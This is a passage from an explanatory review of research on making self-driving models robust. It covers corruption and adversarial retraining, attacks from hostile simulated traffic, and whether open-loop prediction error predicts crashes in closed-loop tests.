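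Training also improved robustness to unfamiliar corruptions, but by a little over half as much as on the trained ones. The best version had an extra input channel describing the image's frequency content, which helps with blur and noise. This channel changes the network as well as the data, so the fifth row is the fairer test of the training mix. In that row, searching for the worst corruption strengths beat using all altered copies by about one point on single and unseen corruptions, and by nearly six on combined ones. Shen and colleagues reported no error bars, citing cost, so a one-point difference may be chance. The search also saved time, as the full method passed the other methods' final scores after about a tenth of their training time.

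The comparison does not show that this approach beats the pixel-level training described earlier, because none of the methods compared involved training on pixel changes like those of FGSM or PGD. The adversarial baseline in the table disturbs feature statistics inside the network instead.

The unseen corruptions were also fairly close to the trained ones. Motion blur and zoom blur resemble the blur used in training, and Shen and colleagues suggest that blur and whitening can help approximate snow and frost. The variety of the training mix mattered too. In an additional experiment in their preprint, a model trained only on brightness shifts gained 1.6 points on the unseen corruptions. Adding blue shifts and blur raised the gain to 2.8 points, and using all nine alterations raised it to 13.8. A developer who trains on one or two corruptions should therefore expect little protection against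 others.

The researchers measured how well robustness transfers by dividing the retrained model's accuracy on unseen corruptions (82.9%) by its accuracy on trained ones (88.4%). The gains in accuracy are better evidence than this ratio (0.94), which is a poor measure of transfer because the unseen corruptions were easier to begin with. Subtracting the gains in the table suggests that the original model scored about 69% on the unseen corruptions and 64% on the others, a ratio of 1.07 without any robustness training. Similarly, the ratio for combined corruptions was 0.84 after training and about 0.81 before.

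Results varied between datasets. The paper's largest improvements, 87% on combined corruptions and 77% on unseen ones, were on recordings from Audi, where the averages were 62 and 33 points. On 11,000 images from Honda, the average gain on unseen corruptions was only 6.7 points. One network, from Comma.ai, gained less than a point on combined corruptions, and its error relative to the original model rose by 8% when every corruption was weighted equally.

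Shen and colleagues sampled the dataset used in the table at five frames per second and randomly split the frames into training and test images. As in the DeepTest experiment, many test images would have been recorded a fraction of a second before or after a training image. The Waymo recordings came with separate training and test folders, and accuracy on unseen corruptions rose by 31 points on them. Accuracy on clean images rose too, by 20 points, so only about 11 points of the improvement were specific to corrupted images.

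### Perturbations from a generative network

*Applying adversarial networks to increase the data efficiency and reliability of self-driving cars* (Kumar, 2022) used the AdvGAN method to make training data. A generator network is trained to make small changes to images that cause a driving model to fail, while a discriminator network is trained to distinguish the altered images from real ones. The generator is also trained to make the altered images hard to distinguish, which should keep the changes realistic. Kumar retrained models on a mixture of original and generated images in a simulator and on a small physical car.

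The simulated car learned from 400 hours of driving by a rule-based program in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Kumar then tested it for 10 minutes each in clear weather, rain and fog. It collided six times, four in rain and two in fog. When the generator altered its images, it collided 56 times. After retraining, it had no collisions in 30 minutes, but it is unclear from the description whether the images in that test were altered.

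The sample is small, but the improvement is unlikely to be chance. If both models were equally prone to crash and the collisions were independent, there would be a 1 in 64 chance that the original model had all six. The collisions may not be independent, though, because a simulated car can hit several things at the same difficult junction. The other model's true collision rate is also uncertain, because a model that averages three collisions per half hour would still have about a 5% chance of finishing a half hour without one.

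The physical car drove around a small track and read traffic signs from a digital display while the room lighting changed. It classified 83% of the signs correctly before retraining and 97% afterwards. Kumar's summary reports an 18% increase in accuracy, but the figures show a gain of 14 percentage points, or 17% in relative terms. The paper does not report how many signs the car passed, and the result concerns sign reading, not steering.

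Neither experiment included a model retrained on random alterations or on more ordinary data, and Kumar reports no repeated training runs. The improvement could come from additional or more varied images, and the generator's search for failures may have contributed nothing. Kumar acknowledges that most tests took place in environments similar to the training data and that the physical car was not tested on new roads or turns, so the study offers little evidence that the robustness extends beyond the models' training conditions.

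### Adversarial training of end-to-end planners

Many end-to-end planners have more parts to protect because they also track vehicles, map the road and predict how others will move. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied min-max training to two such planners, UniAD and VAD, in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*. They first tried four standard methods, which use FGSM or PGD to alter the camera images. Their own method also disturbs the data that passes between the planner's parts. It chooses these disturbances to increase the total error of all the parts, and rebalances the importance of each part every 100 training batches.

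The table shows the average L2 error in metres over the next three seconds of recorded driving. The "standard" columns are averages over the four standard methods. AutoAttack is a stronger combination of attacks.

| Test | UniAD original | UniAD standard | UniAD module-wise | VAD original | VAD standard | VAD module-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.08 | 1.42 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.24 | 1.08 |
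| FGSM | 2.18 | 1.37 | 1.62 | 0.96 | 1.34 | 0.94 |
| PGD | 2.43 | 2.10 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 1.30 | 0.89 |
| AutoAttack | 2.55 | 2.42 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.43 | 1.24 |

For UniAD, the module-wise method cut the error under AutoAttack by 30%. For VAD, standard adversarial training made the planner worse under nearly every attack. VAD did become more robust in the narrow sense that AutoAttack added 0.19 metres to its error instead of 0.62. But after training, its error on ordinary images was much larger, so its plans under attack were further from the reference path than the original planner's.

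Some of VAD's results are hard to interpret because, after module-wise training, its error was lower under FGSM and PGD than with no attack. An attack that worked as intended would not improve the plan. The attacks may have raised the planner's total error, which includes tracking and mapping errors, without making its path worse. If so, an attack aimed at the path alone might do more damage, and the measured errors would understate the worst case.

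Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training on these deliberate attacks helps with natural corruptions. They report that it reduced L2 error by an average of 0.15 metres across contrast changes, frost, snow, spatter and two kinds of noise. This is some of the better evidence that training on one kind of perturbation can improve robustness to another, although the reduction is smaller than the 0.20 metres that the same training added to UniAD's error on clean images. UniAD's error under PGD also varied with the strength of the training noise. It was 1.72 metres at the chosen strength, 2.08 with image noise half as strong and 1.84 with noise twice as strong.

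In CARLA, a fixed noise pattern added to every image lowered VAD's driving score from 37.72 to 25.64. The retrained version scored 35.39 according to the paper's table, but 26.87 according to its text. Depending on which figure is correct, retraining restored most of the lost performance or almost none of it. The paper also doesn't report the retrained planners' simulator scores without an attack.

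### Driving models that combine vision and language

A vision-language model answers questions about images in text, and a vision-language-action model also outputs a path for the car. Recent work has examined how both respond to corrupted images. *Lost in Fog* (2026) adds noise, fog and other alterations to the images from all the cameras of Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter vision-language-action model. The paper measures changes in the model's written reasoning as well as in its path, because a model might keep to a safe path while describing the scene incorrectly.

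A model's score can stay stable on corrupted images even if the model isn't robust. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) reports that the general-purpose model GPT-4o scored 75.75 on driving questions with clean images, 76.58 in fog and 84.08 with a simulated camera failure. It still scored 73.21 with text alone. Much of its apparent robustness may come from answering without relying on the camera. Training on corrupted images could teach a model to do the same if it can guess the answer from the wording of a question or the car's recent motion.

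Attacks are also a concern for newer planners. *Off the Rails* (2026) describes image attacks on planners that generate candidate paths and score them. *AD²* (2026) tests attacks on end-to-end driving agents in closed loop and proposes a detector for recognising attacks while the car is driving.

Other researchers adapt the model during use instead of retraining it beforehand. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines a method that strengthens a model's attention to the image when it answers. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) adjusts planners as conditions change. In severe simulated fog, this adaptation recovered an average of 57.6% of the lost L2 performance across six planners. For example, if fog raised a planner's L2 error from 1 metre to 2, recovering that share would bring it down to about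 1.42 metres. The method recovered only 23.3% of the lost collision performance. In snow, it recovered 26.0% of the lost L2 performance and 19.9% of the lost collision performance. Under changed brightness, it recovered 24.7% and 32.2%, respectively.

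## Does retraining on failures prevent crashes in a simulator?

In simulators, retraining on failures usually makes crashes rarer or milder but does not eliminate them. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) describes an emergency braking system retrained on its own mistakes. The car still hit the obstacle, but at a lower speed. In the best recent results, models trained against hostile simulated traffic had over a third fewer collisions in ordinary traffic than models trained only on recorded traffic.

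### Why the retrained emergency brake still hit the obstacle

Dreossi and colleagues built their braking system in Udacity's driving simulator. The car followed a fixed route while a neural network classified each camera image as "cow" or "not cow". A separate controller braked when an image was classified as "cow". The researchers trained the network on 800 road images, and it classified 95% of the test images correctly. They then varied the cow's colour, orientation and sideways position until they found arrangements in which the car hit it.

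Dreossi and colleagues added misclassified images to the training data and retrained the network, which then classified about 92% of the validation images correctly. In an adversarial arrangement of the scene, the car still hit a cow, but at a lower speed than before retraining. They explain that the retrained network recognised the cow earlier, so the car began braking earlier.

A simple calculation shows how earlier braking can reduce the damage without preventing the crash. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and slows by 7.5 metres per second every second, so it needs 15 metres to stop. Its speed at impact is:

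impact speed = √(v² − 2ad)

Here v is the initial speed, a is the braking rate and d is the distance left when braking starts. If the network first recognises the cow at 5 metres, the car hits it at 12.2 metres per second. Recognising it at 10 metres lowers the impact speed to 8.7 metres per second and halves the crash energy, but a test that only counts collisions would show no improvement.

High accuracy did not prevent the crash because accuracy is averaged over separate images, while braking depends on several similar images in a row. Consecutive images show the same cow from almost the same angle, so a network that misreads the first will probably misread the next few. If its mistakes were independent, a network with 92% accuracy would misread five images in a row only about 3 times in a million.

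The retraining also added very few images. The paper describes them as the images in the original test set that the first network had misclassified, which would be about ten if the test set was the 200 images left out of training. The paper gives no impact speeds or number of runs, so the experiment shows that accuracy and crashes can diverge, but not how much retraining on more images would help.

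In a related trial, Dreossi and colleagues used a training objective that tolerates mild mistakes and penalises confident ones. With the setting that worked best on the failures, the network classified 89% of them correctly, but only 50% of the ordinary test images. Guessing would have done as well on the ordinary images if half of them contained cows. A network that nearly always answered "cow" would produce this pattern if most of the failures were missed cows.

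A more promising idea in the paper is to look only for mistakes that affect whether the car is safe. The researchers analyse the braking system twice, first as if the network were always right and then as if it were always wrong. They search for misclassified images in the situations where the car is safe in the first analysis but unsafe in the second, because safety there depends on the network. In one trial they found a misclassified image of a car too far away to be dangerous, and another of a car close enough to cause a collision. A developer who could label only a few failures would do better to start with those that could cause a collision.

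### Starting the car where the model can barely recover

Unlike the braking network, which only had to recognise an obstacle, a steering model also has to recover from the positions its own errors put the car in. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, searched for positions from which a model could only just recover, and retrained it on them. They used their tool, GenBo, to test DAVE-2, a model that steers from camera images, on a simulated track with no other traffic. The original training data were about 5,000 images from three laps by an autopilot, a control program with access to the exact positions of the car and the track. Like recordings of good human drivers, these images contained few examples of recovery.

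GenBo places the car on the track with a chosen position, direction and speed, and lets the model drive. The model succeeds if it stays in its lane for 12.5 seconds. A boundary pair is two almost identical starts, where the model succeeds from one and fails from the other. The two starts can differ by at most 0.4 metres in position, 3 km/h in speed and 7.2 degrees in direction. In one pair, the model stayed in its lane when it started at about 24 km/h, but left it when it started from the same spot at about 27 km/h.

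To find a pair, the search begins with two neighbouring starts from which the model succeeds. It makes both harder in up to three steps, each moving the car further from the lane centre, turning it further from the road's direction or raising its speed. If the model fails from both of the hardest starts, the method uses binary search, which needs far fewer simulations than testing every step. It tries a pair from the middle of the sequence, then moves to an easier pair if the model fails from both starts, or a harder pair if the model succeeds from both. Limits on position, angle and speed rule out hopeless starts, such as a car already outside its lane.

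To get labels, Biagiola and Tonella ran the autopilot from the same starting state from which the model had failed and recorded its steering for 100 images, or five seconds. They discarded cases in which the autopilot also left the lane. They then combined the new images with the original data and trained a new model from scratch.

For comparison, the researchers also ran a search called (1+1)-EA, a simple evolutionary algorithm that changes one candidate at a time and keeps whichever version makes the car stray further from the lane centre. Because both searches involve chance, they ran each one nine times and trained a new model after every run that found at least one pair. Every model then drove each track 100 times. The table shows the percentage of drives in which the car stayed in its lane for 30 seconds, averaged over the retrained models. The "earlier" model is a checkpoint saved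 before training had finished, and the "final" model had the lowest validation error.

| Track | Earlier model | With GenBo data | With rival data | Final model | With GenBo data | With rival data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training track | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Its mirror image | 16 | 75 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 41.4 |
| New track 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 56 | 72 | 0.143 |
| New track 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.6 |
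| New track 5 | 21 | 86.6 | 70.6 | 70 | 93 | 57.3 |
| New track 6 | 0 | 19.7 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 5.3 |
| New track 7 | 33 | 80.7 | 55.6 | 23 | 78 | 40.4 |
| New track 8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New track 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average without training track | 8.8 | 32.8 | 22.8 | 18.8 | 32.5 | 19.5 |

GenBo's data never lowered the success rate, and raised it substantially on tracks 5 and 7. The retrained models still failed on about two thirds of drives on tracks other than the training track, and there were some tracks they still could not complete.

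Biagiola and Tonella report that the earlier model's average success rate rose 3.7 times. This probably overstates the new data's effect, because the researchers trained each new model until it stopped improving, while the earlier model's training had been cut short. The final model, with an average success rate of 18.8%, is a fairer baseline for both retrained versions. Against that baseline, GenBo's data raised the success rate about 1.7 times.

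The rival search produced the most surprising result, a fall in the final model's success rate on track 3 from 56% to 0.143%. The second figure is a percentage rather than an unconverted fraction (14.3%), since the column's average of 19.5% is correct only on that reading. It also equals one success in 700 drives, which fits an average over seven models, as do the other nonzero figures in the column.

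The rival search found an average of 0.78 pairs per run for the final model, or seven pairs in nine runs. That also matches the seven retrained models, so each probably received one pair and at most 100 new images. GenBo found an average of 5.9 pairs per run, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new data's quality from that of its quantity.

Training on a hundred images from one spot on the track may have made the model worse, but chance could also explain much of the drop. The earlier and final models came from the same training run, yet on track 3 one never succeeded and the other succeeded in 56% of drives. On the mirror-image track, adding the rival method's data raised the final model's success rate from 0% to 41.4%. Success on a single track seems to depend on small differences between models. Training several new models on only the original data would have shown how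 much the results vary without added failures.

### Training against hostile traffic

Another road user can cause the failure, and researchers have trained models against such road users in two ways. One is KING (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022), which generates dangerous scenarios for imitation learning. It uses a mathematical model of vehicle motion to calculate which small changes to the other vehicles' paths would make a collision more likely, then makes those changes.

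Reinforcement learning, unlike imitation learning, needs no labelled examples. The model tries different actions in the simulator and receives a numerical reward, which is higher when the car makes progress and lower when it collides or leaves the road. Training changes the model's weights to make high-reward actions more likely. In hostile traffic, the model has to learn how to escape by trial and error.

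Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, applied this method to models that see camera images of 84 by 84 pixels. They first trained two driving models in a simulated city without an attacker. They then froze those models and trained a third car to cause failures, such as swerving off the road while crossing a junction. Finally, they froze the attacker and retrained the two driving models with it in the scene. They report that the retrained models collided and left the road less often. Because the attacker was frozen, the models may have learned to handle its particular behavior without becoming safer around other hostile drivers.

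CAT (closed-loop adversarial training), which Zhang, Peng and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps updating the attack as the driving model improves. It starts from recorded traffic and uses a motion-prediction network to propose several paths that a nearby vehicle might take. It then picks the path with the highest score:

score = P(attacker's path) × P(ego path, given the attacker's path) × P(collision, given both paths)

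The first factor is the probability of the attacker's path in real traffic. The second is the probability that the ego vehicle would respond by following a given path, which CAT estimates from the model's recent driving. If the ego vehicle's path is certain, a violent swerve with a probability of 0.02 and a 90% chance of collision scores 0.018. A late merge with a probability of 0.2 and a 30% chance of collision scores 0.06, so CAT chooses the merge. The first factor keeps the attacks plausible, although a common manoeuvre can still leave the ego vehicle unable to avoid a collision.

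A later method, VCAT (2024), directs the attacker towards the driving model's weaknesses and adds a curiosity signal that encourages it to try new situations. This signal could help keep the attacker from repeating one successful trick, which is a common problem with these methods.

### Adding one collision for every recording

*Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) produces more varied attacks by starting from the crash. The method adds a new vehicle to a recorded scene and chooses when, at what angle and at what speed it will hit the ego vehicle. A network trained to predict traffic backwards in time then generates a path the new vehicle could have taken to the crash. Simple rules reject vehicles that mostly stand still or turn too sharply. Because the method chooses the crash first, one recording can produce a side impact, a rear-end collision or a head-on crash.

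The researchers took 500 recorded scenes from Waymo's motion dataset and added one collision scenario for each, so half of the training scenarios were adversarial. They trained the driving model by reinforcement learning for a million steps in MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator. The model's inputs were the car's own motion and a description of its surroundings similar to the output of lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances, not camera images.

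Liu and colleagues tested the models on 100 ordinary scenes and on the same scenes with an Adv-BMT attacker added. For comparison, they trained other models with attacks from CAT and two other generators, STRIVE and SEAL. In the table, "fixed" means the researchers generated all the attacks in advance, and "adaptive" means the attacks responded to the model's recent driving. The collision rate is the share of test runs with a collision.

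| Added training scenarios | Collision rate, ordinary | Collision rate, adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 30% |
| CAT, fixed | 14% | 29% |
| STRIVE, fixed | 13% | 29% |
| SEAL, fixed | 12% | 31% |
| Adv-BMT, fixed | 11% | 25% |
| CAT, adaptive | 10% | 22% |
| Adv-BMT, adaptive | 9% | 22% |

The paper's summary reports 20% fewer collisions than previous work. This matches the drop in ordinary scenes from 14% with CAT to 11% with Adv-BMT, a difference of three scenes in 100. The difference is probably not just luck in training, because it is averaged over eight training runs and individual runs varied by only about two points. A different set of 100 scenes might still give a different gap.

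The adversarial test also favours Adv-BMT, because its own generator made the test scenarios. Only the model trained on Adv-BMT's attacks was tested against the same kind of opponent that its training included, so the ordinary scenes are the fairer comparison.

Making the attacks adaptive mattered at least as much as the choice of generator. It lowered CAT's collision rate by four percentage points in ordinary scenes and seven in adversarial ones, and almost closed the gap between CAT and Adv-BMT. These results fit the idea that a model soon learns to avoid a fixed set of attacks. A fixed attacker aims for where the recorded car was at a certain moment, so a model can escape by driving slightly faster or slower than the recorded driver, without learning to react to the attacker.

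A model can also avoid collisions by hardly moving, but the model trained with fixed Adv-BMT attacks completed slightly more of its route than the one trained without attacks. On average, it completed 73% of the route in ordinary scenes, compared with 72%, and 63% in adversarial scenes, compared with 60%.

Liu and colleagues also tried a version in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the attacker. This should be more realistic, since real drivers brake or change lanes when someone drives dangerously nearby. The resulting model completed slightly more of its routes than the one trained with the simpler version, but it collided slightly more often, in 12% of ordinary scenes and 27% of adversarial ones.

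### Why survivable scenarios may teach more

An attacker rewarded only for collisions may create crashes that no driver could avoid. These crashes are poor training material for reinforcement learning, which works by comparing the results of different actions. If braking, swerving and accelerating all end in the same crash with the same penalty, the model cannot learn which was best. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Attacks to Curricula* that such scenarios can also make a model overcautious. They designed a training method, AlignADV, to make these scenarios rare.

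The researchers count a scenario as survivable if a rule-based expert drives through it without a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. This test can be wrong in both directions. The expert brakes for threats from the front or side and accelerates away from threats behind, but it has no rule for swerving, so it may fail where a skilled driver would escape. It may also survive only because it has information the model lacks about where every other vehicle will be in the next moments.

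AlignADV doesn't simply delete the scenarios that the expert fails. It retrains the scenario generator to produce fewer of them, using direct preference optimisation, a method better known from the training of chatbots. The generator receives pairs of attacking paths for the same scene, one survivable and one not, and training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × (change in log-probability of the survivable path − change in log-probability of the other path))

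The changes are relative to the original generator. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.05, controls how strongly each pair counts. Before training, both changes are zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the survivable path and halves the probability of the other, the loss falls to 0.659. When the expert fails against every proposed path, the generator learns to prefer the paths that let the expert get further.

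After this training, the number of unsurvivable paths fell from 606 to 20, and the survivable share rose from 96.05% to 99.87%. The attacks stayed about as dangerous, with an average shortest time-to-collision of 0.58 seconds both before and after. Unsurvivable paths could have done real harm even though they made up only about 4% of the original paths, because the method trains on the proposed path most likely to cause a collision, and unsurvivable paths are probably more common among those.

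The second part of AlignADV selects scenarios for the model to practise based on its predicted performance, rather than in a fixed order from easy to hard. Every 25,000 steps, a separate network predicts the current model's chance of success in each stored scenario, and the method weights each one by 1 minus that chance. A scenario with a predicted success rate of 20% gets a weight of 0.8, so the model practises it eight times as often as one with a predicted success rate of 90%. Difficulty also increases gradually, because the chance of generating a new attack at the start of each training run rises from zero to 90% by halfway through training.

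This way of choosing scenarios depends on a generator that makes survivable ones. The predicted chance of success in an impossible scenario stays near zero however much the model learns, so the method would keep choosing it. Simply preferring difficult scenarios could therefore waste more training time than choosing at random.

Mei and colleagues trained their models on 382 Waymo scenes and tested them on 98 others, again in MetaDrive. The models received the positions and motion of surrounding vehicles and a description of the road instead of camera images, so they had to react to other vehicles but not detect them. The table shows average collision rates per test run, their variation between training runs, and the average share of the route completed.

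| Training scenarios | Collisions, ordinary | Route completed, ordinary | Collisions, adversarial | Route completed, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed traffic only | 18.65% ± 2.70 | 73.69% | 40.31% ± 1.49 | 65.77% |
| CAT | 15.95% ± 1.30 | 75.73% | 35.77% ± 1.95 | 67.68% |
| Survivable attacks, random choice | 14.79% ± 2.57 | 77.84% | 33.27% ± 1.34 | 70.10% |
| Survivable, chosen by fixed difficulty scores | 14.70% ± 2.32 | 74.47% | 35.50% ± 4.37 | 66.21% |
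| Survivable, chosen by past results | 14.85% ± 1.07 | 77.13% | 34.97% ± 1.85 | 69.22% |
| Full AlignADV method | 11.80% ± 1.78 | 79.30% | 31.37% ± 3.51 | 71.66% |

Compared with training on replayed traffic alone, the full method reduced collisions by 37% in ordinary scenes and 22% in adversarial ones. Because both rates fell, the model would collide less often on any mix of the two. It also completed more of its routes, so the drop in collisions did not come from stopping. Still, it collided in roughly one of every eight ordinary scenes, each only nine seconds long, which would be far too often for a real car.

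The evidence that survivable scenarios alone help is weaker. Replacing CAT's attacks with survivable ones lowered the ordinary collision rate by 1.16 points, which is less than the variation between training runs. The adversarial collision rate fell by 2.5 points, a clearer difference. The model trained with CAT completed more of its routes than the one trained on replayed traffic, so CAT's results show no sign of the overcautious driving that Mei and colleagues warn about.

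Choosing scenarios by difficulty helped only when the method predicted the model's current ability. When it relied on fixed difficulty scores or past results, the collision rate in ordinary scenarios was about the same as with random choice, and the rate in adversarial scenarios was higher. Mei and colleagues attribute this to outdated information, because a scenario that was difficult 50,000 steps ago may now be easy. Their predictor was only 72.9% accurate overall, but 88.5% of the scenarios it ranked as most likely to end in failure did.

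One input to the predictor is a "behavioural fingerprint", a record of how the current model would steer and accelerate in 149 standard situations. Removing it lowered the predictor's accuracy only from 72.9% to 72.8%, so most of the useful information must come from the other inputs, such as the model's intended actions in the scenario and estimates of how well those actions would turn out.

The paper also reports that AlignADV needed 40.6% fewer training steps than CAT to bring the ordinary collision rate below 16%. CAT reached its final rate of 15.95%, just under that threshold, only near the end of training, so a different threshold could give a quite different reduction. The step count also excludes the simulations needed beforehand to retrain the generator and train the predictor.

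Mei and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both tested CAT, so comparing their results gives a rough idea of how well such gains hold up. Both teams used Waymo scenes, the same simulator and the same learning algorithm. In ordinary scenes, adaptive CAT reduced collisions by about 29% in Liu and colleagues' tests, from 14% to 10%, but by only 14% in Mei and colleagues' tests. In adversarial scenes, the reductions were about 27% and 11%. The teams tested on different scenes and attacks, so the results don't contradict each other. But since CAT's benefit was at least twice as large in one of two such similar studies, a lead of two or three points over a rival method in a single study is weak evidence that a method is better.

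## Do smaller prediction errors mean fewer crashes?

Prediction error is a poor guide to how often a model crashes. In a 2026 experiment, fine-tuning on generated near-collisions cut one planner's L2 error on such scenes by 88% but barely changed its collision rate in closed-loop tests. Similar training raised another planner's L2 error but nearly halved its collisions. Large errors usually mean bad driving, so an open-loop test can show that a model is unfit to drive, but a good score doesn't show that it is safe.

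### Two models with the same average error

Suppose two steering models each process 100 images from ten seconds of driving at 10 metres per second. Model A differs from the human driver's steering angle by 1 degree on every image, alternately to the left and to the right. Model B matches the human driver on 90 images but steers 10 degrees too little on ten consecutive images at a bend. Both have an average error of 1 degree.

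In a closed-loop test, model A's car sways slightly but stays in its lane. Model B's car veers for a full second and ends up about 3 metres off its line, on the verge or in oncoming traffic. The two models have different MSEs, 1 for A and 10 for B. But a model that was wrong by about 3.2 degrees on every image, again alternating, would have the same MSE as B and might still stay in its lane.

### Steering error and completed trips

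Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how closely steering error and driving success are related. They trained 45 steering models on driving by an expert program in the CARLA simulator. The models differed in amount of training data (12 minutes to 80 hours), network depth, number of cameras and training settings. Each model then steered on 25 trips, in a town and weather not in its training data, while the expert program controlled the speed. The researchers compared the share of trips each model completed with its steering error on recorded drives.

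The table shows the strength of the correlation, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Open-loop measure | Test images | Correlation with success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | Front camera | 0.39 |
| MSE | Front camera, with disturbances added to the steering | 0.54 |
| MSE | Three cameras | 0.77 |
| Average absolute error | Front camera | 0.61 |
| Wrong general direction (left, straight or right) | Front camera | 0.65 |
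| Error above a set fraction of the steering angle | Front camera | 0.64 |

When error is measured the usual way, as mean squared error on front-camera images, it accounts for only about 15% of the variation in driving success (a correlation of 0.39, squared). Adding images from side cameras raises this to 59%, probably because they show the off-centre views that a model has to recover from. Codevilla and colleagues left out the worse half of the models on each measure, which usually lowers a correlation. The lower figures are still the relevant ones, because a developer who compares a model before and after retraining is normally choosing between two decent models.

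Two of their models closely resemble the invented example. They had similar prediction errors, but one made a large error in a turn and crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. The other completed most of its trips.

In one of their comparisons, a developer who looked only at the MSE in the training town would have rejected a change that made the model drive better. The change was augmentation with random blur, noise, masked rectangles, and shifts in contrast and brightness. In the training town, it nearly doubled the MSE, from 0.0007 to 0.0013, while the share of completed trips rose from 76% to 88%. In the new town, the MSE fell from 0.0166 to 0.0051 and completed trips rose from 4% to 36%. Each test had only 25 trips, so the gain of three trips in the training town may be chance, but the gain from one trip to nine in the new town probably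 isn't.

Better open-loop measures predict driving performance less well than these results suggest. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) retested two of the improved measures in a harder simulation. The correlation with a broader driving score was 0.22 for the general-direction measure and 0.56 for the relative-error measure. The paper's new measure reached 0.69, which leaves about half of the variation in that score unexplained.

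### Open-loop and closed-loop tests on the same roads

In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) ran open-loop and closed-loop tests on the same simulated roads, using two steering models from the Udacity competition, Autumn and Chauffeur. A model passed the open-loop test if its average error was below 2.5 degrees, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. Autumn passed the open-loop test but failed the closed-loop one in 44% of 50 scenarios, and Chauffeur did so in 34%. The tests agreed in the rest. In one run, the error was below 1 degree on every image, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre because the small errors accumulated.

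The researchers repeated the comparison with 90 scenarios and a third model, Komanda, in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021). The disagreement rates were 45.5% for Autumn, 63.3% for Chauffeur and 60.0% for Komanda. Adding up the results for the three models gives these totals:

| | Passed closed-loop test | Failed closed-loop test |
|---|---|---|
| Passed open-loop test | 44 | 150 |
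| Failed open-loop test | 2 | 74 |

Failing an open-loop test reliably predicted failure in closed loop, which occurred in 97% of those cases. But the models also failed 77% of the closed-loop tests where they had passed the open-loop test, only slightly below their 83% failure rate across all closed-loop tests.

The researchers' choice of limits explains part of the disagreement. They derived the 2.5-degree limit by calculating that a car travelling at 30 km/h in a straight line 2.5 degrees off course drifts about a metre in 2.7 seconds. But a 2.5-degree error at the front wheels makes a car keep turning, and a typical car would be about 4 metres off its line after that time. A stricter limit would have caught more of the failures in advance. However, the rank correlation between steering error and distance from the lane centre doesn't depend on the limit, and it was below 0.5 for all three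 models.

Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as certain road types or weather, in which a developer could rely on the open-loop result and skip the slower simulation. None of the rules they found was more than 71% accurate at predicting when the open-loop and simulation results would agree.

### L2 error and the ranking of planners

The evidence for end-to-end planners is similar. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for seven planners on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA with traffic that reacts to the car. UniAD had the lowest L2 error, at 0.73 metres, but the second-lowest driving score, at 37.72. Hydra-NeXt had a larger error of 0.92 metres and the highest score, 65.89. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, but the seven pairs of results in its table give about −0.14.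 A correlation of −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with a better score. With so few planners, neither figure is clearly different from zero.

A planner can even have a low L2 error without any data about the road. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving, in which a small network given only the car's own speed and acceleration matched the best planners. Most of those recordings show simple driving, where the car moves over the next three seconds much as it did over the last three.

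More varied recordings make L2 error somewhat more informative. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five planners on a wider range of driving behaviour. AD-MLP had the largest L2 error and also drove worst in closed loop. But UniAD drove best, completing 47% of its test runs successfully, even though VAD had the smallest error.

NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, uses recorded traffic to check whether a four-second plan would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress. Across eight planners, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM's overall score and the Bench2Drive driving score. This correlation is much stronger than the one for L2 error, although eight planners is a small sample.

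However, the driving score combines progress with violations, so it isn't a crash rate. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle. A planner that completes the route but hits one vehicle therefore scores 60, higher than the 50 for a planner that stops safely halfway. This may help explain why the driving score correlated more strongly with NAVSIM's progress measure (0.83) than with its collision measure (0.45). Collision scores also varied little across the eight planners, from 97.8 to 99.5.

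### NeuroNCAP counts crashes directly

*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) is a closed-loop test of imminent collisions, modelled on the crash-avoidance tests of Euro NCAP, the European safety rating for new cars. A neural renderer learns a three-dimensional scene from about 20 seconds of real driving, and can then produce camera images from new positions and with vehicles moved. The planner uses these images to plan a path. A controller turns the path into steering and acceleration, a simple vehicle model moves the car, and the renderer produces the next images.

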